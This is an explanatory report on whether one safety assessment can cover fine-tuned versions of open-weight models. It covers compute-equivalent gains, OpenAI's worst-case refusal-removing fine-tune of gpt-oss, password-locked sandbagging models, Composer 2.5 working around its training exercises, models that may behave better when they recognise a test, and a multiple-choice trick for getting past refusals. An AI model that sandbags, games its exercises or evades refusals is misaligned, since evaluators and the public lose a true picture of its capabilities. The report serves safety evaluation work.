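For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and maths. GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much compute, so on those tests the fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the gain from several kinds of fine-tuning, and the compute each kind needs as a share of the original training compute.

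| What the fine-tuning taught | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and questions about time | 0.1% |
| Answering questions with a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on one test | 0.01% |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
| Science and maths, from carefully cleaned text | About 5 in science and technical subjects, over 67 in maths | 10% |
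| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to particular tasks. For example, Toolformer's estimated gain was equivalent to having 20 times its training compute on some tasks, but not on all of them.

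The enormous figure for InstructGPT partly reflects the choice of unit. More pretraining is a very inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions, so any method that directly targets this skill will look equivalent to a huge amount of pretraining. Some improvements required no training. For example, asking a model to reason step by step had an estimated gain of more than 9 on many tests.

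The estimates describe models from before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve reasoning. The usual cost of under 1% no longer holds for every modification (see Cursor's coding models below). In 2023, a tuner also often started with a model whose developer had done little to bring out its abilities. Many open-weight models have now already had extensive reinforcement learning, which may leave less for a later tuner to bring out.

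### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how much capability fine-tuning could still add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which are probably better than most attackers' methods.

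One part of the training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact. The team then trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on the hacking puzzles that security specialists use for practice and competitions.

The researchers compared the biology version with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They didn't give those open-weight models the same malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them.

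In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. On one that asked for long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the browser, and some to greater knowledge or skill. The tuned model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that task.

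It beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Removing refusals did not help because the original gpt-oss never refused these tests, and the browser rarely helped. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and handling tools, which OpenAI had already trained extensively. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none added more than four percentage points.

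OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models without substantially advancing them. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead with it.

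They also identify a weakness in this kind of comparison. If each developer shows only that its model poses only slightly more risk than the open models already available, the risk could reach a dangerous level through a series of small increases.

OpenAI ran most of these tests on its own product, which it had an interest in releasing. But it could have tested only the released version, which refused, and learned much less about what an attacker could do. The biology result is strong evidence that refusals can hide a large part of what a model can do. The cybersecurity result is harder to generalise from, because gpt-oss lacked the general skills that long attacks require. A model with those skills might gain much more from the same training. The team notes that its training sets were small and its tools simple.

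### Knowledge left out of pretraining

OpenAI had cut several of the biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half. This seems to have had little effect on the model's knowledge. It did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they filtered out documents related to biological threats, and their strictest filter removed about 8% of the main pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no visible loss on unrelated questions.

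The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning it throughout, whereas a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

In a second experiment, the team took a model pretrained on unfiltered data and suppressed its knowledge with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered ones on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The suppression quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Harmless fine-tuning could restore access to knowledge a model still held but couldn't supply knowledge it had never learned.

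These models are small, and the largest attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. A well-funded attacker could train for much longer, and nobody knows how much text would be enough to supply the missing knowledge. Measuring that knowledge was also difficult. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so O'Brien and colleagues used subsets that are harder to answer with such shortcuts.

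Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the test included a passage containing the answer, such as a search tool might return. Circuit breaking helped in this case, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

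### A modification larger than the original

The fine-tuning in these studies was small compared with pretraining, but this was not the case for Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but did not mention this in its launch post. Users soon found out, and Moonshot confirmed it in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2026) that describes Cursor's work as continued pretraining and "high-compute" reinforcement learning.

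Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). If so, the modification used about three times as much compute as the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", but Robinson's quoted words refer to compute. The figure is Cursor's own and depends on how the company counted. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, many of which change the weights very little.

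Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the models on three programming tests. For Kimi K2.5, it gives scores Cursor measured with its own software, along with the scores Moonshot reported for the two public tests.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, measured by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
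| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's largest gain over Kimi is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which closely resembles the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests fixing bugs in public software, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points above Cursor's measurement of Kimi but only 0.7 points above Moonshot's figure for Kimi. The two Kimi scores differ by almost eight points because Cursor and Moonshot used different software to run the test.

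Cursor also found that both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose during reinforcement learning. The rise in the best score suggests that Composer 2 learned to solve some problems that it could not previously have solved in that number of attempts. It is unknown how many of these problems the original model could have solved with many more attempts.

Cursor built a successor, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi model in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went to its own additional training, almost six times the share used to train the original Kimi model. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points more than its predecessor.

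The training also had side effects. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild deleted features of a program. In one case it recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover temporary file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct missing code. These were ways around the exercise, and they also show skill at reverse engineering, which is useful for breaking into computer systems. A score for ordinary programming would not have revealed the workarounds or the skill.

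### Why the share of compute is a poor guide

Toolformer's fine-tuning used about a thousandth as much compute as its pretraining and matched the gain from a twentyfold increase in training compute on some tests. Composer 2's fine-tuning used about three times as much compute as training its original model, Kimi K2.5, and may have gained less than a point on a well-known public test. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Kimi K2.5 was already a strong programming model, while Toolformer started out unable to use tools. That difference is the main reason compute predicts so little about the gain from fine-tuning, since much depends on what the original model can almost do already.

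A small fine-tuning run can greatly change what a model does when the ability is already in the weights but something blocks its use, such as gpt-oss's refusals, an unfamiliar answer format or a tool the model has never used.

The share of compute can even rank modifications in the wrong order. O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of their models' pretraining data, but would be only 0.002% for a model pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. The larger model would probably have more latent ability for the fine-tuning to bring out, yet the modification would look thirty times less significant by this measure.

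A large fine-tuning run can add little to what a model can do for several reasons. The training may repeat what the developer has already done, as it largely did in OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment. In reinforcement learning, the problems may be so hard that the model fails every attempt. The model may lack the relevant knowledge altogether, in which case even training on text about exactly the right subject may restore it only slowly.

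A very high share of compute, as with Composer 2, is still a good reason for new tests, because no developer would use three times a model's original compute without expecting it to improve at something. A low share is not as good a reason to skip them. A legal threshold based only on the share of compute would catch Composer 2 but miss a small fine-tuning run that removed the refusals from a model with dangerous knowledge.

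## Can one assessment of the original model cover its fine-tuned versions?

One assessment can cover a model's fine-tuned versions for dangerous capabilities if the testers fine-tuned the model at least as well as anyone who modifies it later will, and still found its capabilities well short of dangerous levels. It can't cover refusals or other behaviour, because fine-tuning can change those without making the model more capable.

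The argument for a single assessment runs as follows.

1. Testers choose tasks that a model would have to manage before it could help cause a particular serious harm.
2. They get the best performance they can on those tasks, using prompts, tools and their own fine-tuning.
3. The best score is below the level they judge dangerous, and the gap is the safety margin.
4. Nobody who modifies the model later will beat the testers' best score by more than the margin.
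5. So every later version will also stay below the dangerous level, and the first assessment covers them all.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it is too weak to do the harm, even with every restriction removed. An early draft of SB 1047 similarly counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after fine-tuning.

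The choice of tasks is already a weak point. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will always miss some routes to harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, add that commercial pressure could lead testers to pick tasks the model does badly on. If the tasks leave out a skill that matters, a margin on the other skills does not protect against harm from that one.

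### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous once it scores 60% on a test of computer intrusion. With careful prompting, the original model scores 35%. The testers then fine-tune it on similar problems, and it scores 48%. The safety margin is 60 − 48 = 12 points. If they had only used prompting, they would have reported a margin of 25 points, and the first competent fine-tune would have reduced it to 12.

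| Later change (invented figures) | Best score | Does the margin cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist repeats the testers' fine-tuning | 48% | Yes, with 12 points left |
| A company adds better tools and prompts, worth 8 points | 56% | Yes, with 4 points left |
| Someone else improves the company's version by another 8 points | 64% | No |
| A group trains the model on private expert data, worth 15 points | 63% | No |
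| A modifier removes the refusals | 48% | Yes for capability, but the old safeguard results no longer hold |

When one modifier builds on another's work, the margin has to cover their combined improvements, even though each one is smaller than the margin. The figure for removing refusals assumes that the testers measured the 48% score on a version that didn't refuse. If refusals had lowered that score, removing them could raise it.

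The margin also has to cover measurement error. On a test of 100 independent questions, a score of 48% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way. The true figure could be 58%, which would leave 2 points for everything later modifiers might add. With 400 questions, the interval narrows to about 5 points either way.

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends in its example evaluation protocol that testers repeat the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. But METR expects most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold is in the right place. In the example, the experts' figure of 60% could easily be wrong by more than the margin.

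### How large the margin should be

METR's protocol tells testers to adjust the measured score for improvements that could come after the test, and to allow for other people's fine-tuning before a developer releases a model's weights. To estimate the size of such improvements, METR (2024) ran a series of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server, writing a small program or answering a difficult question with the help of a browser. (An agent is a model running inside software that lets it take actions.)

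The pretrained GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded about 30% of the time with the same simple agent software. That gain is roughly as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to choose the best of eight actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

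These results suggest that a margin of 12 points would be far too small for a raw pretrained model, but might be enough for one whose developer had already trained it well to act as an agent. They are only a rough guide, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, its tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, and it expected that substantial further improvement was possible.

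### How well testers can find a model's ceiling

Testers can't try every modification that a determined person might make. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) proposes that testers do some basic fine-tuning, then judge how easily someone else could fix the remaining failures. A model may fail because it refuses on ethical grounds, gives up early or runs into a software bug. A little more training or a small repair would fix these problems, so testers should either make the fix or count the attempt as a success.

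A model may also fail because it reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point. Testers should try to train such weaknesses away on practice tasks, but if one causes a failure in the final test, that failure counts as real. Some habits help on one task but hurt on another. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of its token budget. METR lets testers either correct these habits in the final test or work on them in practice and accept what remains.

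Afterwards, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR suggests checking these claims later by having another team try to beat the score, and by comparing the projected performance with what the model achieves. When it published the guidelines, METR had not used this method for a full evaluation, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

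METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a model with a deliberately hidden ability. Natural examples are rare, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models of about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tasks included programming, maths, finding errors in code and multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability returned.

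On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one area of maths also unlocked the others. In some cases, training on one subject unlocked a second subject that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. Testers could have the same problem with any model that is better at a task than the people or models that write the examples.

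The team also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the locked model for correct answers but gave it no good examples to copy. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and finding errors. It worked less well in maths, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there was rarely a correct answer to reward.

Newer work mostly confirms that fine-tuning can unlock these models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. ("Sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test.) Its method, which changes one feature of the model's internal activity to match an honest reference, recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between honest and locked performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

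Le and colleagues found the right feature using school science questions, and changing it also brought out hidden hazardous knowledge. But the feature differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the hiding. Testers who don't know why a model is doing badly may need to look for several features. Supervised fine-tuning remains the most widely used way to bring out hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

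*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) questions how much these successes prove. If almost any method can unlock a test model, a method's success on it is little evidence of how that method would do on a harder case. The paper describes new test models with extra training, one stage of which makes them more resistant to unlocking by prompting and another to unlocking by further training.

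Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. Real hidden abilities may be less prominent inside a model than ones that researchers have just trained into it. In a small artificial task, unlocking models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired it later. The team also did not try to make its locks resist fine-tuning, as a developer that wanted to deceive an auditor might.

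The largest gap in the argument for a single assessment is that a password-locked model already has the ability being tested. The experiments show that fine-tuning can often recover an existing ability, which is a good reason not to rely on prompting alone. They can't show how much ability someone could later add with new data, better tools or a much longer training run.

### Whether later modifiers can beat the testers

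Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats testers as stand-ins for the people who might misuse a model, so the two groups' labour and skill have to be compared. A hundred full-time testers probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to adapt the model, and are probably more skilled. But the whole community of open-source developers has more labour and skill than the testers, and it keeps publishing better methods that anyone can copy. The testers can use those methods too, but only if they test the model again.

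*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might exploit a model into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download. Testers therefore have to match the skill and resources of the most capable group that might share a modified version.

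A developer testing its own model has the advantage of specialist staff, plenty of compute and its own training methods. Its assessment is probably enough to cover changes made by a hobbyist with a small LoRA adapter, or by a company tuning the model on insurance claims. It is much less convincing for a modifier such as Cursor, which reports using more compute than the original model needed. METR designed its example protocol to take about a month on a budget of a few million dollars, and a test on that scale can't substitute for a modification larger than the original training.

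Data can matter as much as computing power. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that could use its private database of software vulnerabilities to train a model on better examples than the testers had. To allow for this, they recommend conservative thresholds. In the worked example, a rule against releasing any model that scores above 50% would leave a margin of at least 10 points for surprises. But nobody can measure the effect of data they haven't seen, so the right margin is largely a guess.

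The argument also weakens with time. METR considers a month of failed attempts to improve a model "moderately good evidence" that nobody else could improve it hugely without a large effort. But the testers may have missed a simple trick, and general progress may later make a difficult improvement easy. If new methods added 4 points a year to the best score in the worked example, the 12-point margin would disappear in three years.

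Clymer and colleagues deal with this by limiting a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) to a fixed period, after which the developer needs a reassessment, but downloaded weights have no such end date. The level of capability that counts as dangerous can also change. Tse and colleagues note that the same capability may be acceptable in a society with strong defences but not in one without them, so better security or better screening of DNA orders could restore some of the safety margin that new methods had used up.

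### Refusals and behaviour

If testers really have found the most a model can do, their assessment also covers every weaker version. Tests of the model's refusals don't carry over in this way, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals entirely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) holds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

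A single assessment can still account for the loss of refusals by measuring the model's capabilities with its refusals removed, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. If the model is too weak to be dangerous without refusals, it doesn't matter whether a later fine-tune preserves them, but if it is safe only because it refuses, the original assessment doesn't cover a modified version. The developer of a closed model can also keep its filters and monitoring on for a customer's fine-tune, although it may need to check that they still catch the tuned model's harmful output.

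Behaviour is harder to cover in advance. Testers can check that the original model stays within its assigned task and doesn't deceive its user, but the experiments on emergent misalignment show that narrow training can change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. A margin on a capability test doesn't protect against this, because a model can become less honest while its score stays at 48%. Testers could assume that every modified version will behave as badly as it can, but the case for safety would then depend entirely on what the model is able to do, which is the inability argument.

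A single assessment can remain useful for only a limited time. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to argue first that a model is unable to cause serious harm, then that controls such as monitoring would prevent it, and later that evidence shows the model behaves well. They think systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities, so developers could no longer rely on a safety margin when arguing inability. Both later arguments require the developer to keep the weights secure. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability.

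### Releasing weights on the strength of one assessment

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything a developer does before release more important. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, go further and want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, regardless of how the released version behaves.

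Under their framework, developers would attack their own model before release, using methods such as fine-tuning it, editing its weights and merging it with other models. They would release the weights without restriction only if the remaining risk was acceptable, both for the original model and for versions that others might later create by removing safeguards or training it for harm. The framework also sets a lower danger level than it would for a closed model. In the worked example, lowering it from 60% to 55% would cut the margin from 12 points to 7.

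Redwood Research doubts that any one test can cover all of a model's fine-tuned versions. A developer can choose testers who are more capable than a particular group of attackers, but probably can't find testers who match what the entire machine-learning research community could do over the years that the weights will circulate. Redwood Research suggests forecasting how methods will improve or repeating the tests as they do. Repeating the tests helps most when the developer still controls the weights and can respond to a bad result. Goemans and colleagues likewise think that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight, because the developer can't effectively take the model offline.

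These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can accept both by doing the worst-case test and then leaving a larger margin for error. Tse and colleagues want the test done before a developer makes a decision it can't reverse, while Redwood Research questions how much the result can prove. Tse and colleagues also say that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models, and they don't claim that the test settles the matter. They want developers to retest the affected parts when the training data, the training methods, the tools or the form of release change materially.

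It can also delay the decision. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it more widely through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model if a partner had elicited more from it than the company's own testers had.

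## Would repeating the tests show what had changed?

Repeating the tests would usually reveal a large loss of refusals. A loss of two or three points is easy to miss with the few hundred prompts that many safety tests contain. A repeated test can also give the wrong result if fine-tuning changes the form of a model's replies and the grading software misclassifies them.

### How many prompts a test needs

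Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards, and each figure comes from 500 prompts. The model gave 10 harmful answers before and 20 after. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, testers compare it with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. For refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each from n prompts, the standard error is

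√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.0196 + 0.0384) / 500] = 0.0108.

The drop of 0.02 is 1.9 standard errors. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, which an unchanged model would exceed only 5% of the time. So the testers would report no significant change, even though the number of harmful answers had doubled.

If the true rates are 98% and 96%, a test with 500 prompts per model will detect the drop slightly less than half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the drop has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 1,140 prompts per model. Detecting a drop from 98% to 97% equally reliably would take about 3,800. Large drops are much easier to detect. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its harmful-response rate rose by more than nine standard errors on only 330 prompts.

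A finding of "no significant change" is also weak evidence that nothing changed. In the example, a 90% confidence interval for the drop in refusals runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. A regulator might instead ask the developer to show that refusals fell by less than one point. Even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, the developer would need about 2,400 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing this.

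### Giving both models the same prompts

These figures assume that each model gets its own random selection of prompts. If both models get the same prompts, one model can't score worse just because its prompts were harder, and only the prompts on which the two models differ affect the comparison. Let b be the share of prompts that only the original model refuses and c the share that only the tuned model refuses. The drop is b − c, and its standard error is

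√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

Suppose the tuned model answers the same 10 harmful requests as the original and 10 new ones. The drop is still two points, but it is now 3.2 standard errors. If the tuned model instead answers 15 new requests and refuses 5 that the original answered, the drop is 2.2 standard errors. The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the drop falls from 1,140 to about 380 in the first case and 780 in the second. If the two models' failures were unrelated, using the same prompts would not help.

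*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls paired comparison a "free" improvement, since the testers have to run the prompts anyway, and recommends it wherever feasible. The developer has to keep the original model and the exact prompts, because a published percentage is not enough for the comparison.

Chance also affects the answers, because a model normally picks its tokens with some randomness. It may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Testers can reduce it by asking each question many times and averaging the results, which in controlled experiments lets them detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

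### How much the scores vary

Fraser and colleagues measured how much such details matter. They saved 150 versions of their Llama and Mistral models at different points in training and gave them the same 440 unsafe requests, using two temperature settings. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of tokens, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.

When researchers tested the same version five times at a temperature of 0.7, the scores varied, generally more for the tuned models than for the originals. One tuned Llama model, asked to write something cruel about Asian students, told the user to be ashamed in one reply and called such students an enemy and a danger to the nation in another.

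Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average rate of harmful answers, but the ranges for the two settings overlapped so much that someone who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite. The higher temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. With more passes through the training data, the harmful rate rose further or stayed at its new, higher level, depending on the model and dataset.

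The largest variation came from the random seed used in training. This is a problem for a company that retrains a model every month with the same settings and relies on the first month's test results. It doesn't make a test of a finished model unreliable, because testers can test the exact weights that go into use.

Fraser and colleagues also tuned a closed model, GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's service, which already included a repeat test. According to the log for one job, training took about 42 minutes, and OpenAI then spent 13 minutes checking the new model against its usage policies before making it available. The tuned models gave harmful answers less often than the original on average, though the scores varied widely, so a test that only counts refusals would have recorded an improvement. But some of their answers to requests for hate speech were more toxic, including a death threat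 about voting, and the original model had produced nothing like that.

Outside testers may not be able to repeat a test like this freely. Partway through the work, OpenAI warned the team that its account had been flagged for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten of the test questions. The team dropped those questions and continued.

### When the benchmark or the grader changes the result

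Vishnubhotla and colleagues took their 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on one benchmark and more on another. A developer that repeated only one of these tests could truthfully report that the model had become safer or less safe, depending on the test.

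The choice of grader had a similar effect. One automated grader checked whether the model had complied with the request, while another, Llama Guard 3, checked whether the answer was harmful. The two results can differ because a model can respond to a harmful request with general information and a warning. For a small Llama model trained on Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers fell between the first and last passes through the data, while the rate of compliance rose overall. The two graders agreed more closely on larger models.

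The most misleading scores came from models that had learned to give very short answers. Models trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, learn to reply with a single letter, and some of them also replied "C" or "B" to harmful questions. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The harmful-response rate of the most accurate 8-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared to rise from 6.8% to 35.8%, but much of the change was in the model's ability to write a sentence.

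To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity along with every safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a very high value suggests that the text is incoherent. They also suggest rewriting the harmful questions in the format of the tuned model's task. A model that answers only in letters can't explain how to make a poison, but it could still pick the right ingredient from a list. They cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which turning harmful requests into multiple-choice questions got past models' refusals.

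The same problem limits an argument for repeat tests that Kaplan (2026) makes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He points out that a flawed grader can still detect change if it makes the same mistakes before and after fine-tuning, because those mistakes cancel out. This assumption is often reasonable, but it fails for the models trained on ARC, whose replies became so unusual that the grader started making new mistakes.

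### Changes that appear only in some settings

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. He made several versions of the training data, in which the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. He then asked the tuned models questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether they would accept more access or resources than a task needed. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's rate of acceptable answers was than that of a model trained only on correct advice.

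| Harmful share of training answers | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged. Both graders that Kaplan used missed the change because it didn't appear in the answers. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change at this level of harmful data. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so a model could pass a repeat test with reasoning on and then behave much worse in use.

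Averages can also hide a change. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the model trained entirely on harmful advice showed no detectable change in its overall score, even though its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan reports the smallest change that each of his tests had an 80% chance of detecting. For self-interest and for accepting human oversight, this was about 3 to 11 points. For harmful requests, where he had only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points. Training on correct medical advice lowered refusals of harmful requests by 31 points with reasoning off. With reasoning on, refusals fell by 9 points, which was too small a change for this test to distinguish from chance.

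He tested only two small models, and he had caused the changes deliberately. He also notes that his questions look like tests, so a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test could pass all of them. He found no sign that this had affected his results, but repeating the same questions after every modification would not solve this problem.

### Measuring change without deciding whether it is harmful

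A regulator may want to know how much a model has changed before asking whether the change is dangerous. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, commissioned outside researchers to study this. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. One is to test the behaviour of both versions, and the other is to estimate the change from facts about the modification, such as its cost.

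One way to compare behaviour is through capability profiles. Testers give each version tasks of increasing difficulty in four broad areas of ability and record the level it reaches in each. The distance between the profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|,

where o is the original model's level and a the altered model's. If fine-tuning changes the levels from 4.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 2.0 to 4.2, 3.0, 3.1 and 2.5 (invented figures), the distance is 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it adds up over successive modifications, as long as each ability keeps moving in the same direction. Ten small changes could then register as one large change if testers compare the last version with the original.

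The other way is to compare answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Suppose both versions get 80% right on questions with four options, but choose the same option only 90% of the time. Their average scores are identical, yet one answer in ten has changed. Two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would agree about 65.3% of the time by chance. The measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend corrects for this:

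(0.900 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.71.

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because a general-purpose model does many things and they want to detect broad changes. This is a weakness for safety, because a model could become much better at one dangerous task without much effect on its four broad scores. The distance between two profiles also gives gains and losses the same weight. Comparing individual answers in a chosen field would be more likely to reveal a narrow change. Neither method measures what a model tends to do, including whether it refuses harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such tendencies to the profile but leave this to future work.

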